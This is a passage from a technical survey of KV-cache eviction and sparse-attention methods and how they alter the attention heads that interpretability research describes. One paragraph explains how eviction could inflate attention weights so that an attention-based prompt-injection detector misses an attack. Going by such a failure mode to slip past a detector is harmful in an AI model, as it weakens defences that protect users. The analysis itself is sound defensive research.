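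| H2O total | 5.05 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | recent | recent |
| SnapKV vote | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | window | window |

With a budget of four tokens, both methods keep the last two and choose two more. H2O keeps the first "Aunt" and "smiled", while SnapKV keeps the first "Aunt" and "Sally". They choose differently because they count attention from different numbers of queries. Seven queries can attend to "Sally", but only the last one relies on it, so its H2O total stays low. SnapKV counts only two queries, including the last one.

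The table applies H2O once, at the end. If H2O runs token by token, as its designers intended, it deletes "Sally" much earlier. When "so" arrives and the cache first exceeds four entries, "Sally" has a total of 0.25, against 0.65 for "smiled" and 3.85 for "Aunt", so H2O deletes it. Three tokens later, when the head computes its query for the second "Aunt", the cache has no matching key. The head puts half of its weight on the first token, the sink, and splits the rest evenly among four tokens unrelated to the answer.

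SnapKV keeps the right tokens here only because the prompt ends where it does. If the user next asks what Aunt Sally did, this head can no longer attend to "smiled", although other heads may still have it cached.

### Unequal budgets for heads and layers

H2O and SnapKV select tokens separately for each head but keep the same number for every head. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts the heads into two kinds before the model receives any user text. Retrieval heads keep the full cache, while streaming heads keep only the sink and the most recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM.

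To sort them, Xiao and colleagues attach a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to each key-value head and blend two versions of its output:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{sink and recent tokens only}$$

All gates start at 1. The training texts are long passages from books with ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in them, which the model has to repeat at the end. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the gates, so as to minimise

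$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.05 \sum |\alpha|$$

The first term is the squared difference between the model's final hidden vectors with and without the gates, measured only where the model repeats the passkeys. The second pushes every gate towards zero. A gate therefore stays high only if restricting its head would noticeably disturb the model's recall.

After 2,000 training steps, a threshold on the gates sorts the heads into retrieval heads and streaming heads. If the threshold is 0.5, a head with a gate of 0.4 becomes a streaming head and loses its distant tokens, even though 40% of its blended output came from full attention during training. The engineer sets the threshold to get the desired share of retrieval heads. Xiao and colleagues kept 25% of heads as retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, and a group presumably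 has to keep its full cache if any of its query heads needs it.

At these settings, both models stayed close to full attention on most LongBench tasks and could still find a hidden sentence, which Llama-3-8B did in texts of up to about a million tokens. In Llama-2-7B, DuoAttention cut memory use during decoding by up to 2.55 times and made decoding up to 2.18 times faster. In Llama-3-8B, it cut memory use by up to 1.67 times and made decoding up to 1.5 times faster. A streaming head always loses everything between the sink and the recent window, however relevant, while a retrieval head loses nothing.

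Other methods vary the budget more gradually. According to Liao and colleagues, PyramidKV varies it by layer and Ada-KV by head. Varying it by layer makes sense because some layers can lose far more tokens than others. In *Quest*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that they could drop over 90% of cached tokens in most layers of LongChat-7B, but less than 10% in the first two, while raising perplexity by less than 0.01. Adaptive budgets make heads harder to compare, since one head may ignore a token that is missing from another head's cache.

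### Skipping tokens without deleting them

Quest, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, keeps the whole cache and chooses afresh for every query. It divides the cache into pages of, say, 16 tokens. For each page it stores the smallest value $m_c$ and the largest value $M_c$ that any key in the page has in each coordinate $c$. When a query $q$ arrives, the head computes

$$U = \sum_c \max(q_c m_c,\; q_c M_c)$$

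The query's dot product with any key in the page is at most $U$. The head ranks the pages by this bound, loads the top $K$, and computes ordinary attention over their tokens.

The bound can be higher than the largest dot product in a page, but never lower. For example, if a page holds the keys (1, −2) and (3, 0) and the query is (2, −1), the dot products are 4 and 6. The smallest values in each coordinate are 1 and −2 and the largest are 3 and 0, so the bound is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8. A second page in which every key is (3.5, 0) has a bound of 7 and a true dot product of 7. If there is room for only one page, Quest loads the first, even though the second holds the better match.

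Quest reduces how much data is read from the cache, but the full cache still takes up memory. With 16 tokens per page and a budget of 4,096 tokens out of 65,536, the stored minima and maxima are 1/16 the size of the cache and the chosen pages are another 1/16, so the hardware moves an eighth of the data. For texts of 32,000 tokens, Tang and colleagues report that attention ran up to 7 times faster and that the whole model, with weights rounded to 4 bits, ran up to 2.2 times faster.

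Because every token stays in memory, a later query can read any of them. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "A is B. C is D. A is". In the head they plot, "B" gets very little attention until the final "is", when it gets a lot. The head in the Aunt Sally example behaves the same way, so a selector could skip "Sally" for the query from "hugged" and read it for the query from "Aunt".

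A skipped token's cache entry can still be read later, but the effects of skipping it can persist. If a head skips a token that it would have read under full attention, it writes a different vector into the residual stream at the current position. Later layers compute keys and values from that vector and store them, and reading the skipped token later doesn't correct those entries. Wrongly evicting a token does more damage, because it changes the stored entries in the same way and also removes the evicted token's own keys and values.

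Tang and colleagues compared skipping with eviction by hiding a passkey in 10,000 tokens of meaningless text. The model processed the text first and then received the question one token at a time. With a budget of 64 tokens, Quest found the passkey in 99% of cases, while H2O and StreamingLLM found it in 1%. Even with 512 tokens, H2O reached only 3%, because it had deleted the passkey before the question arrived. This order puts eviction methods at a particular disadvantage, but it also occurs when people upload a document to a chatbot and ask about it in a later message.

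### Prompts and generated text meet different caches

SnapKV and Quest don't change prefill, and neither does H2O if it runs only during decoding. Full-attention findings about how a model processes a prompt therefore still hold in all three cases. But if a researcher studies the model as it generates 500 tokens, the attention heads are working with an incomplete cache under SnapKV and H2O, or reading only part of the cache under Quest.

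StreamingLLM and DuoAttention can also change how a model processes the prompt. DuoAttention processes a prompt in chunks, and after each chunk its streaming heads discard all cached tokens except the sink and the recent ones. The long-context tests used chunks of 32,000 tokens, so on a shorter prompt the deletions should affect only what the model generates afterwards. Smaller chunks use less memory and would make the deletions begin earlier in the prompt.

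The phase also affects how far published comparisons can be trusted. H2O needs the full table of attention weights to compute its totals, which is impractical for long prompts. In their DuoAttention experiments, Xiao and colleagues therefore ran it with ordinary prefill and simulated decoding for the last 50 prompt tokens. Tang and colleagues started counting attention only at decoding in their 100,000-token test. These versions ranked the tokens in a long text by the attention they received from a few dozen or a few hundred queries, whereas the original totals cover every query since a token entered the cache, so some of the poor results reported for H2O on very long texts come from modified versions of the method.

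### Long reasoning and the random baseline

The early methods use a token's past attention to predict its future attention. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so this prediction has to hold for longer than the 512 generated tokens in the SnapKV check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *LazyEviction* that tokens in such text, typically a condition stated in the problem or an intermediate result, often lose the model's attention and regain it many steps later. H2O may delete them in the meantime.

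For each token, they measured the longest gap between successive moments when it received noticeable attention, meaning a weight above a small threshold such as 0.0001. Over 90% of tokens had a gap of more than one step, but this includes tokens whose longest gap was only two steps. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had a longest gap of under 175 steps. The other 20% went at least 175 steps without noticeable attention before receiving it again.

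LazyEviction uses these gaps to decide what to delete. It waits for a fixed number of decoding steps before each round of deletions, always keeps the tokens from that interval, and scores the older ones by

$$I_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{steps since last attention}}{\text{longest gap so far}}\right) + \frac{1}{\text{longest gap so far}}$$

LazyEviction can score two tokens differently even if the model last attended to both 50 steps ago. If the first token's longest gap between uses is 100 steps, it scores about 0.62, because the model has returned to it after a longer gap before. If the second token's longest earlier gap was only 10 steps, it scores about 0.11 and is deleted first. A token that the model has not attended to since generating it scores zero.

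An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 74.7% with a full cache on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the cache halved, it scored 72.7% using LazyEviction and 62.2% using H2O. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.4% with LazyEviction and to 56.0% with H2O.

Liao and colleagues saw the same drift over shorter distances. They split the last 512 tokens of a reasoning text into four windows and compared which earlier tokens each window attended to most. The sets differed, especially when each set was small, but most tokens that mattered to the last window had mattered to at least one earlier window. *G-KV* therefore carries old scores forward and shrinks them by, for example, 20% at each round of deletions, so a maximum score falls to about half after three rounds without attention. With a budget of 512 tokens, *G-KV* did nearly 20%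 better than other methods on a mathematics competition.

All this work assumes that scoring tokens better produces a better cache. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a policy that computes no score. The policy keeps the whole prompt and deletes generated tokens at random, independently in each key-value head. The paper compares it with SnapKV, extended to delete tokens during decoding, and with three newer methods. R-KV adds a penalty for tokens whose keys resemble others in the cache, VaSE scores tokens by their value vectors, and TriAttention predicts future attention from statistics collected in advance.

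Across four models and six tasks in mathematics, science and programming, random deletion did about as well as TriAttention, the best of the others. Wang and colleagues then gave the other methods the same protection for the prompt. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, with 1,024 entries per head, the accuracies were:

| Rule | Prompt not protected | Prompt protected |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% |
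| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| VaSE | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Recent tokens only | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% |

TriAttention, which protects the prompt by default, scored 86.4%, and full attention scored 93.9%. Much of SnapKV's deficit came from losing parts of the question. When the question was protected, even a plain window of recent tokens beat all three scored methods in the table. Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning models keep restating the results they are using, so deleting one copy rarely removes the information. They also argue that earlier studies found random deletion much worse than scored methods because the random baselines had lost the prompt.

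Random deletion also produced 32 to 43% more tokens per second in vLLM than TriAttention, which has to stop and score the cache before each deletion. It is still 6.5 points less accurate than full attention in this example. The result applies to short prompts followed by long answers. If the prompt is a 100,000-token report, protecting all of it saves almost no memory, so this experiment doesn't show how well SnapKV's vote works on the long prompts it was designed for. Wang and colleagues did not test H2O.

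The difficulty may show on programming problems, whose prompts are several times longer than those of the mathematics problems and take up part of the budget. In the main comparison, random deletion did significantly worse in only one case, on programming problems, where Qwen3-32B scored 80.6% with random deletion and 83.4% with TriAttention.

Losing facts that appear only once is a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode once in a reasoning text and asked for it 57 rounds of deletion later. With random deletion, the model never reproduced it. SnapKV preserved it in 0.4% of cases, VaSE in 34% and R-KV in 84%. R-KV plausibly did best because its penalty spares keys that are unlike the rest. TriAttention, the strongest of the scored methods on the reasoning tasks, preserved the passcode in only 1.6% of cases.

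## What eviction does to attention heads and to findings about them

According to P3, the difference between the analysed and the deployed computation affects the quantities that interpretability findings describe. For post-hoc sparsity, part of this can be shown algebraically, because an exact formula gives the change in a head's output when it loses some of its tokens. It is harder to establish whether the head still plays the same role in the model afterwards, and the evidence is mixed.

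### The error in one head

Suppose a head gives weight $A_j$ to token $j$ under full attention, and an eviction method has deleted a set of tokens $E$. The missed mass is the total weight on the deleted tokens, $r = \sum_{j \in E} A_j$. Let $o_{\text{keep}}$ be the average value vector of the remaining tokens and $o_{\text{evict}}$ that of the deleted ones, both weighted by attention. The full-attention output is a mixture of the two:

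$$o = (1-r)\,o_{\text{keep}} + r\,o_{\text{evict}}$$

With the deleted keys gone, softmax divides by a smaller sum. Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, $1/(1-r)$, and the head outputs $o_{\text{keep}}$. The error is therefore

$$o_{\text{keep}} - o = r\,(o_{\text{keep}} - o_{\text{evict}})$$

The same formula covers query-time selection, since a skipped token also drops out of the softmax sum. The formula assumes that the head's query, keys and values are the same as under full attention, which is no longer strictly true once an earlier layer's output contains an error.

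Here is a head with four tokens, whose values are single numbers to keep the arithmetic short:

| Token | Value | Weight, full attention | Weight, last two evicted | Weight, first evicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.15 | | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | | 0.10 |
| Output | | 1.1 | 0.625 | 1.2 |

Evicting the last two tokens gives a missed mass of 0.2. Their average value is 3 and that of the remaining tokens is 0.625, so the output changes by 0.2 × (0.625 − 3) = −0.475. An eviction method that ranks tokens by attention would make this choice, but deleting the first token instead would change the output by only 0.1, even though it raises the missed mass to 0.5. If the first token's value were 1.2 instead of 1, deleting it would remove half the head's attention without changing the output.

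A small missed mass can also change a head's output a lot. Suppose a head puts 98% of its weight on an attention sink with a value of zero and 2% on a token with a value of 10. Its output is 0.2, all from the second token. Evicting that token gives a missed mass of only 0.02, but the output drops to zero. Heads that put most of their weight on a sink are common. In *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, Kang and Yoo (2026) bound the error by $2r$ times the distance from the average value to the most extreme one, where $r$ is the missed mass. A small $r$ therefore guarantees a small error only if no value is extreme.

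Eviction also differs from an ablation that sets a token's value to zero. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* that a zeroed value contributes nothing to the output, but its key still counts in the softmax sum, so the other tokens' weights don't change. In the example, zeroing the last two values gives an output of 0.5, while evicting the tokens gives 0.625. To predict the effect of eviction from an ablation, a researcher has to remove the keys too.

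Eviction multiplies a head's attention weights on the remaining tokens by the same factor, $1/(1-r)$, so the ratios between them stay the same. If a head attends to "Sally" ten times as much as to "smiled", it still does after eviction, as long as both tokens are in its cache and its query has not changed. The absolute weights do change, and some tools depend on them. The prompt-injection detector for vLLM, for example, treats low total weight on the legitimate instruction as a sign of an attack. If eviction keeps the instruction but deletes other tokens that held half of the head's total attention, a weight of 0.3 on the instruction becomes 0.6. A detector that used attention weights computed after eviction, with a threshold set under full attention, could then miss an attack.

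### How much attention goes missing

Kang and Yoo measured missed mass in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 16 English tasks in LongBench. They ran the model with its full cache, recorded its queries, keys and values, and worked out which tokens SnapKV would have kept with a budget of 128 tokens per head. For queries made while the model generated its answer, they added up the attention weight each had placed on the tokens SnapKV would have deleted.

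On average, SnapKV missed 16.7% of the attention. Across all combinations of text, layer and head, the median was 9.4%, but in one combination in ten it missed more than 43%. The remaining weights grow by about 10% at the median and by 75% when 43% of the attention is missed.

These numbers are high partly because the budget is small. It is an eighth of the 1,024 entries in the SnapKV results described earlier, and under 2% of the longest prompts, which Kang and Yoo truncated to 7,500 tokens. Choosing tokens with knowledge of future attention would have reduced the missed mass by 32%, to about 11%, so most of the loss comes from the size of the budget rather than the choice of tokens.

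All the queries in this measurement came from a run with the full cache, whereas a model that had lost those tokens would soon compute different queries. The figures therefore describe how much attention a head loses at first, before the errors feed back into it.

The same experiments give good reasons not to read 16.7% as a measure of damage. Kang and Yoo tried to repair the cache after eviction, first by grouping the deleted entries into eight clusters per head and putting an average entry for each cluster back into the cache. This recovered 36% of the lost mass, but the LongBench score fell by 0.48 points. In another version, they raised the weights of kept tokens to compensate for deleted ones, which closed 57% of the gap in the softmax sum but changed the score by only 0.02. The error formula explains how this can happen, since the head regains attention mass but places it on the wrong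 content. Gu and colleagues, who keep a quarter of the cache instead of a fiftieth, are more positive about averaged entries. They find that averages read inside the softmax recover deleted content far better than a separate memory does.

Kang and Yoo got their oddest result by changing only when SnapKV deletes prompt tokens. They kept its choice of tokens but delayed the deletion until the model had produced its second answer token, as well as its first, with the full cache. At 128 entries per head, this raised the LongBench score of Llama-3.1-8B from 42.22 to 46.33, about the same as the 46.24 it gets without eviction. Across five models and three cache budgets, the average rose from 35.34 to 44.17, compared with 44.33 for the full cache.

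Very short answers explain only part of this. About 11% of answers ended before any deletion, but the gain was also large on summaries of government reports, where the model writes about 99% of the text after the deletion. On those summaries, a closely related version that chooses tokens using the queries of those first two answer tokens raised the score from 22.3 to 32.6. The full cache scored 33.8.

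Kang and Yoo suggest that the first tokens of an answer set its direction and that the compressed cache is good enough to continue it. They say they infer this from comparisons and have not isolated it. It also doesn't hold equally for every model. On the older Llama-3-8B, postponing the deletion by a single token made the score slightly worse, and the model needed a much longer delay to recover most of the loss. Where postponement works, scores return to the full-cache level even though the heads read the same reduced set of prompt tokens as under ordinary SnapKV, so the attention mass that heads miss can be almost completely unrelated to task performance.

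### From a head's output to the model's output

A change in one head's output is a change in the residual stream, and every later layer reads from that stream. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, follow it through. Each head's error passes through its output matrix, and the errors of all the heads in layer $\ell$ add up to

$$\Delta u_\ell = \sum_h W_O^h\, r_h\,\big(o^h_{\text{keep}} - o^h_{\text{evict}}\big)$$

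The errors that eviction causes in different heads are vectors, so they can cancel or reinforce one another. A large error in one head may do no harm if another head's error points the other way.

The change $\Delta u_\ell$ then affects the model's prediction both directly and through later layers. The residual stream carries the change unaltered to the end of the model, where a final normalisation and one more matrix convert the stream into scores for the next token. Along the way, the change slightly alters the input to later MLPs and attention heads, which alters their outputs, and the heads may attend to different tokens. Hwang and colleagues can calculate the direct effect from an ordinary full-cache run by summing $\Delta u_\ell$ over all layers and approximating the normalisation as linear. They treat the later layers' responses as error in their estimate.

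To see how good that estimate is, they applied many different eviction patterns to Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench texts and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities actually moved. They then checked how well several quantities ranked the patterns from harmless to harmful:

| Quantity computed in advance | Rank correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|
| SnapKV's attention scores for the evicted tokens | 0.45 |
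| Size of the errors in the heads' outputs | 0.53 |
| Direct effect on the prediction, one entry at a time | 0.67 |
| Direct effect on the prediction, all entries together | 0.77 |

Measuring exactly how much each head's output changes, rather than how much attention it lost, raises the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.53, because neither measure shows whether the change matters to the prediction. Following the change to the end of the model and counting all the deletions at once both bring larger gains. A correlation of 0.77 still leaves a good deal unexplained, probably because of how later layers respond. Those responses matter most for circuit analysis, since a circuit is a claim about how later heads use what earlier heads wrote.

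Errors also pass from one token to the next through the stored keys and values. Hwang and colleagues tested SnapKV on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compressing the cache for generated tokens twelvefold. SnapKV lowered the model's score by 16.8 points when the limit was 2,048 generated tokens and by 25.4 points when it was 8,192. They attribute the larger loss to errors building up over repeated deletions.

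That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the fall in SnapKV's own score from 64.8% to 58.8% as the limit rose. A higher limit should not change an answer that the model had already finished within the lower one. Either sampling noise was large or some other setting changed with the limit. Hwang and colleagues propose an eviction rule that deletes the entries whose removal is estimated to change the prediction least. With that rule, the loss stayed between 3.8 and 5.8 points across both models and all the limits they tried.

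### Retrieval heads

Long-context compression most directly affects one head-level finding, the existence of retrieval heads. Wenhao Wu and co-workers named these heads in 2024 and gave a test for them. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked the model about it, and tracked each head's attention as the model wrote the answer. A head counted as copying a token from the hidden sentence if its largest attention weight was on that token when the model wrote it. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copied in this way.

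Fewer than 5% of heads qualified. When Wu and co-workers switched those heads off, models failed to find the sentence and made something up. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

The error formula gives a fairly clear prediction for this test under eviction. All the remaining weights grow by the same factor, so the token with the largest weight still has the largest weight if it remains in the cache. A retrieval head should therefore score the same as it did without eviction if its cache still holds the hidden sentence and its query hasn't changed, and score zero if the cache has lost the sentence. Under eviction, the finding that a head retrieves describes what it does when the relevant tokens are still in its cache.

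*Native Sparse Attention*, a 2025 DeepSeek paper on a trained form of sparse attention, argues that pruning a model after training leaves structures such as retrieval heads vulnerable. It cites a measurement from *MagicPIG*, a 2024 paper by Zhuoming Chen and others, in which the 20% of tokens with the most attention received only 70% of the total. That figure describes how widely attention spreads. The inference about retrieval heads is *Native Sparse Attention*'s own, and the figure doesn't support that inference very well. A retrieval head puts its largest weight on the token it is copying, so that token would be among the first that a top-20% rule keeps.

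Eviction is a danger to retrieval heads because it chooses which tokens to keep before the query that needs them exists. It may delete a token that earlier queries didn't use, and a retrieval head can't copy a deleted token. The passkey test with Quest and H2O, in which H2O deleted the passkey before the question arrived, is much better evidence of this danger than a figure about coverage.

Gu and colleagues show more cleanly that heads differ in how many cache entries they need. They compressed the cache of Qwen3-0.6B to a quarter of its size and tested the model on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, at 8,000 tokens. A learned rule ranked the tokens within each head. With the same budget for every head, the model scored 58.86, against 70.01 with its full cache. They then kept the total budget the same but gave each head just enough entries to cover a set share of its attention, equal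 across heads and measured at the last token of the prompt. The score rose to 67.60.

The gain depended on which heads got which budgets. When Gu and colleagues gave the same set of budgets to the wrong heads, the score fell to 57.14, below the score for equal budgets. So heads are not interchangeable in storing text, at least in a model this small. We can't tell from this experiment what the heads with large budgets use them for.

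### One fact, a few heads

Wang and colleagues, whose random eviction rule did so well on mathematics, also ran the most direct test of which heads need to hold a fact. They inserted a made-up definition, such as "Let zq = 4729", into model-written reasoning for MATH-500 problems and fed the text to Qwen3-4B. The model processed another 1,536 tokens, during which the cache went through 15 rounds of eviction, and then had to give the value. In each run, the experimenters kept the definition in selected key-value heads and deleted it from all the others. Random eviction applied to everything else in the cache.

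Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads per layer. Keeping the fact in all eight is the same as keeping it everywhere, so one "head" in this experiment is presumably one of the eight in every layer. The model gave the right value in these shares of several hundred texts:

| Where the fact survived | Correct value |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
| Those two heads together | 60% |
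| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight heads | 99% |

Wang and colleagues describe this as copies pooling across heads, one of two kinds of redundancy that they say protect a reasoning model from eviction. The word "redundancy" can mislead here, because a backup copy should work on its own and no single head's copy did. The result looks more like each head supplying part of the evidence.

The jump from 3% and 1% to 60% also exaggerates how strongly the heads interact, because the model has to get all four digits of the value right. If the digits were independent, a 3% success rate would correspond to 42% per digit, 1% to 32%, and 60% to 88%. Guessing would give 10%. On this view, each of the two heads writes some weak information into the same residual stream, and the sum is enough to determine most digits.

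Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a finer measure, the share of the drop in the right answer's log-probability that the surviving copies made up for. It runs from 0 (fact deleted everywhere) to 1 (fact kept everywhere). When an answer required two facts stored in different heads, the two copies together scored 0.31, slightly more than the sum of their separate scores, 0.10 and 0.16.

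In another version, the researchers split the definition across heads token by token, so that no head kept two neighbouring tokens. The model still retrieved the value in 33% of texts, compared with 39% when the same amount of the definition was kept in whole sentences. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which one retrieval head copies a passage from start to finish. If the first digit survives only in one head and the second only in another, different heads have to copy them.

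The passcode test from the previous section suggests that a model can fail to recall a fact even when copies of it remain in the cache. Each round of random eviction keeps about 94% of the entries, so a given copy has roughly a 3% chance of surviving 57 rounds. With 36 layers of eight key-value heads, that would leave about nine copies of every passcode token in random places, but the model never reproduced the passcode. With two well-chosen heads and the fact intact in every layer, it reproduced the passcode 60% of the time.

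On ordinary mathematics problems, it hardly matters which heads keep which tokens. Wang and colleagues compared random eviction with a separate draw for each head against a version in which every head kept the same tokens. Of the tokens between 1,000 and 2,000 positions back, 78% remained in at least one head with separate draws, but only 16% with a shared draw. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.4% with separate draws and 87.1% with the shared one. The reasoning text repeats the necessary information so often that the model can read a later mention instead.

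That substitution visibly changes an attribution graph. An edge from the first mention of an intermediate result becomes an edge from the third mention, although the same heads may be reading it. All of this comes from a single model, and Wang and colleagues caution that which heads carry a fact will vary between models.

### Heads that matter for reasoning

DuoAttention sorts heads by how much the model's recall of hidden passkeys suffers when those heads lose their distant tokens. It works well on models that give short answers, but Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* that it works badly on reasoning models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The two models write Python programs about equally well with a full cache. When DuoAttention shrank the cache, the Instruct model still did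 fairly well, but the reasoning model got worse.

The reasoning model tended to get stuck in loops with R-KV, which deletes tokens in every head. With DuoAttention, it instead kept writing coherent text but lost track of its reasoning and used up its token limit before reaching a solution. Du and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads are the wrong heads to protect when a model has to reason at length.

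Their own method, RLKV, keeps DuoAttention's gates but replaces the passkey task with actual problem-solving. Training goes as follows:

1. The model writes four solutions to a mathematics problem with the gates at their current settings.
2. Each solution earns a reward if its final answer is correct.
3. Reinforcement learning shifts the gates towards settings that make the better solutions more likely, while a penalty pushes every gate towards zero.

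The model's weights stay fixed. The 3,000 training problems are ones it could already solve, because the aim is to find which heads it needs for abilities it already has. The penalty weakens as rewards fall and switches off when they drop below a threshold. Without that safeguard, closing gates made the model worse and rewards rarer, and the penalty then closed the remaining gates. After training, as in DuoAttention, only the key-value heads with the highest gate values keep their full cache.

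This cut the cache by 20 to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in three reasoning models with four to eight billion parameters. Du and colleagues call the protected heads "reasoning-critical".

The term "reasoning-critical" is stronger than the experiment supports. A high gate means that solutions get worse when a head loses its distant tokens, which could happen for several reasons. One is that a head that keeps only the sink and the latest tokens soon loses the problem statement, which comes at the start of a text that may run to thousands of tokens. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain window of recent tokens failed because it lost the prompt. Some reasoning-critical heads may therefore just be the ones the model uses to reread the question. Retraining the gates with the prompt protected in every head would show how many heads still count as reasoning-critical.

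The comparison between the two Llama models has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues argue that it isolates the effect of writing long chains of reasoning, but the two models also have different weights, so the heads may have changed roles during training.

Even with these reservations, the result limits how far one can generalise from a list of important heads. DuoAttention and RLKV use the same gates to identify which heads to protect, but they select different sets of heads because they test them on different tasks.

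### Do the same heads still do the work?

Successful compression may not confirm interpretability research, though it appears to. Researchers identified retrieval heads under full attention, and the models still worked after engineers protected such heads and cut back the rest. Treating this as confirmation assumes that the models would have failed if the classification had been wrong.

A head that DuoAttention protects has a missed mass of zero, so the error formula gives no error for it, and it behaves differently than under full attention only if its input changes. A finding about such a head should mostly survive. The experiment by Gu and colleagues also suggests this, since assigning the right budgets to the wrong heads worked worse than giving every head an equal budget.

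But the argument is partly circular. DuoAttention protects the heads whose restriction harms recall, and recall then survives. This shows that the model can do without distant tokens in the other heads, but not that the protected heads are the ones Wu and co-workers described. Many seem not to be. In Llama-2-7B, where each head has its own keys and values, Xiao and colleagues protected 25% of heads, but fewer than 5% pass the copying test. They may have protected more heads than necessary, or many heads may help with recall without ever attending most strongly to the token being copied. The weak and complementary copies in the Qwen3-4B results make the second explanation plausible.

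The competing interpretation is that a model has enough redundancy to keep its behaviour even when different heads become responsible for it. Kamath and colleagues suspected that later heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku make up for earlier ones that stop attending. This interpretation also fits the distribution of facts across heads, the near-equal results of shared and separate random draws, and the recovery of SnapKV's scores when deletion is delayed by one token. Under SnapKV or H2O, every head loses tokens according to its own past attention, so no heads are protected or guaranteed to keep the same role.

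These results show which heads are sufficient, but not which heads the model uses when all of them are available. Two heads are enough to recover a four-digit number in 60% of texts, and half the heads are enough for DuoAttention's recall in Llama-3-8B. With the full cache, the model might use different heads even for the same text. The three strongest heads in Qwen3-4B might supply nearly all the information, or the other five might be able to supply enough without them. Wang and colleagues' method could test this by deleting the fact from those three and keeping it in the other five.

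The corresponding experiment for an eviction method in use is to run the model with its reduced cache, ablate the heads identified under full attention as responsible for an answer, and check whether the model still gives that answer. If it does, other heads are now producing it.

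## Attention trained to select tokens: NSA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention

When a method deletes or skips cached tokens in an already trained model, full attention is the natural baseline for measuring the damage because the model was trained with it. That reason doesn't apply to a model trained with a selector choosing which tokens each query could read.

DeepSeek has published two attention designs that are trained to select tokens. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) replaces ordinary attention from the start of training. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which the company uses in V3.2, converts an existing full-attention model through further training.

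### Three branches in every NSA head

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, split each head into three branches that read the same text in different ways.

- The compression branch divides the text into overlapping blocks of 32 tokens, with a new block starting every 16 tokens. A small learned network merges the keys of each block into one key and the values into one value. The query attends to these merged entries, which give it a coarse view of the whole text.
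- The selection branch reads individual tokens, but only from 16 blocks of 64 tokens each. It always reads the first block and two local ones, and it chooses the other 13 by score.
- The sliding-window branch reads the latest 512 tokens.

The output of the head at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the three results:

$$o_i = \sum_{c} g_i^c \;\mathrm{Attn}(q_i, K^c, V^c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the three branches. A small network computes the gates $g_i^c$, each between 0 and 1, from the current token's vector. The gates don't have to sum to one, so a head can open or close all three branches at once.

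NSA's selection branch scores blocks using the softmax weights that the compression branch has already computed for every merged entry, so it doesn't need its own scoring network. The score of a 64-token block comes from the weights on the merged entries that overlap with it. NSA then adds up these scores over all the query heads that share keys and values, and selects one set of blocks for the whole group. If each head selected its own blocks, the hardware would have to load every block that any head selected.

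This arrangement also solves a training problem. Each block is either kept in the top 16 or dropped, so gradients can't pass through the selection step to improve the scores. But the same weights determine the compression branch's output, and training improves them for that purpose.

Yuan and colleagues also tried two other selectors on a 3-billion-parameter model. One was a scoring network with its own training target, and the other ranked blocks by the bound that Quest uses. Both led to a higher training loss than NSA. DeepSeek nevertheless returned to a separately trained scoring network for V3.2, although that network ranks single tokens and was added to a model that was already trained.

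Each NSA branch has its own keys and values. Yuan and colleagues explain that models learn local patterns fastest, so with shared keys and values, a model might rely on the branch for nearby tokens and never learn to use the other two properly.

Elhage and colleagues describe a head as having a single OV circuit, so it copies the same information from "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at". An NSA head has a different value matrix in each branch, and its gates depend on the current token. It could read "keep" mostly through the window at "in" and mostly through the selected blocks at "at", and write something different each time. A full description of such a head would need three OV circuits and the gates that weight them. The circuit for the compression branch isn't a fixed matrix, because a network merges the values first.

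### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

To test NSA, Yuan and colleagues trained one model with it and one with full attention. Both have 27 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token, and 30 layers with 64 query heads in four groups. They trained both models on about 270 billion tokens of text in 8,000-token pieces, then on 32,000-token texts.

The NSA paper also reports LongBench results for the full-attention model with four sparse attention methods applied after training. Each was limited to 2,560 tokens per query, about the average NSA reads in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Two of the four are InfLLM, an older method that selects blocks of tokens, and "exact top-n", which computes every attention score and keeps only the highest.

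| Model | Attention when tested | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with full attention | H2O | 0.303 |
| | InfLLM | 0.383 |
| | Quest | 0.392 |
| | Exact top-n | 0.423 |
| | Full | 0.437 |
| Trained with NSA | NSA | 0.469 |

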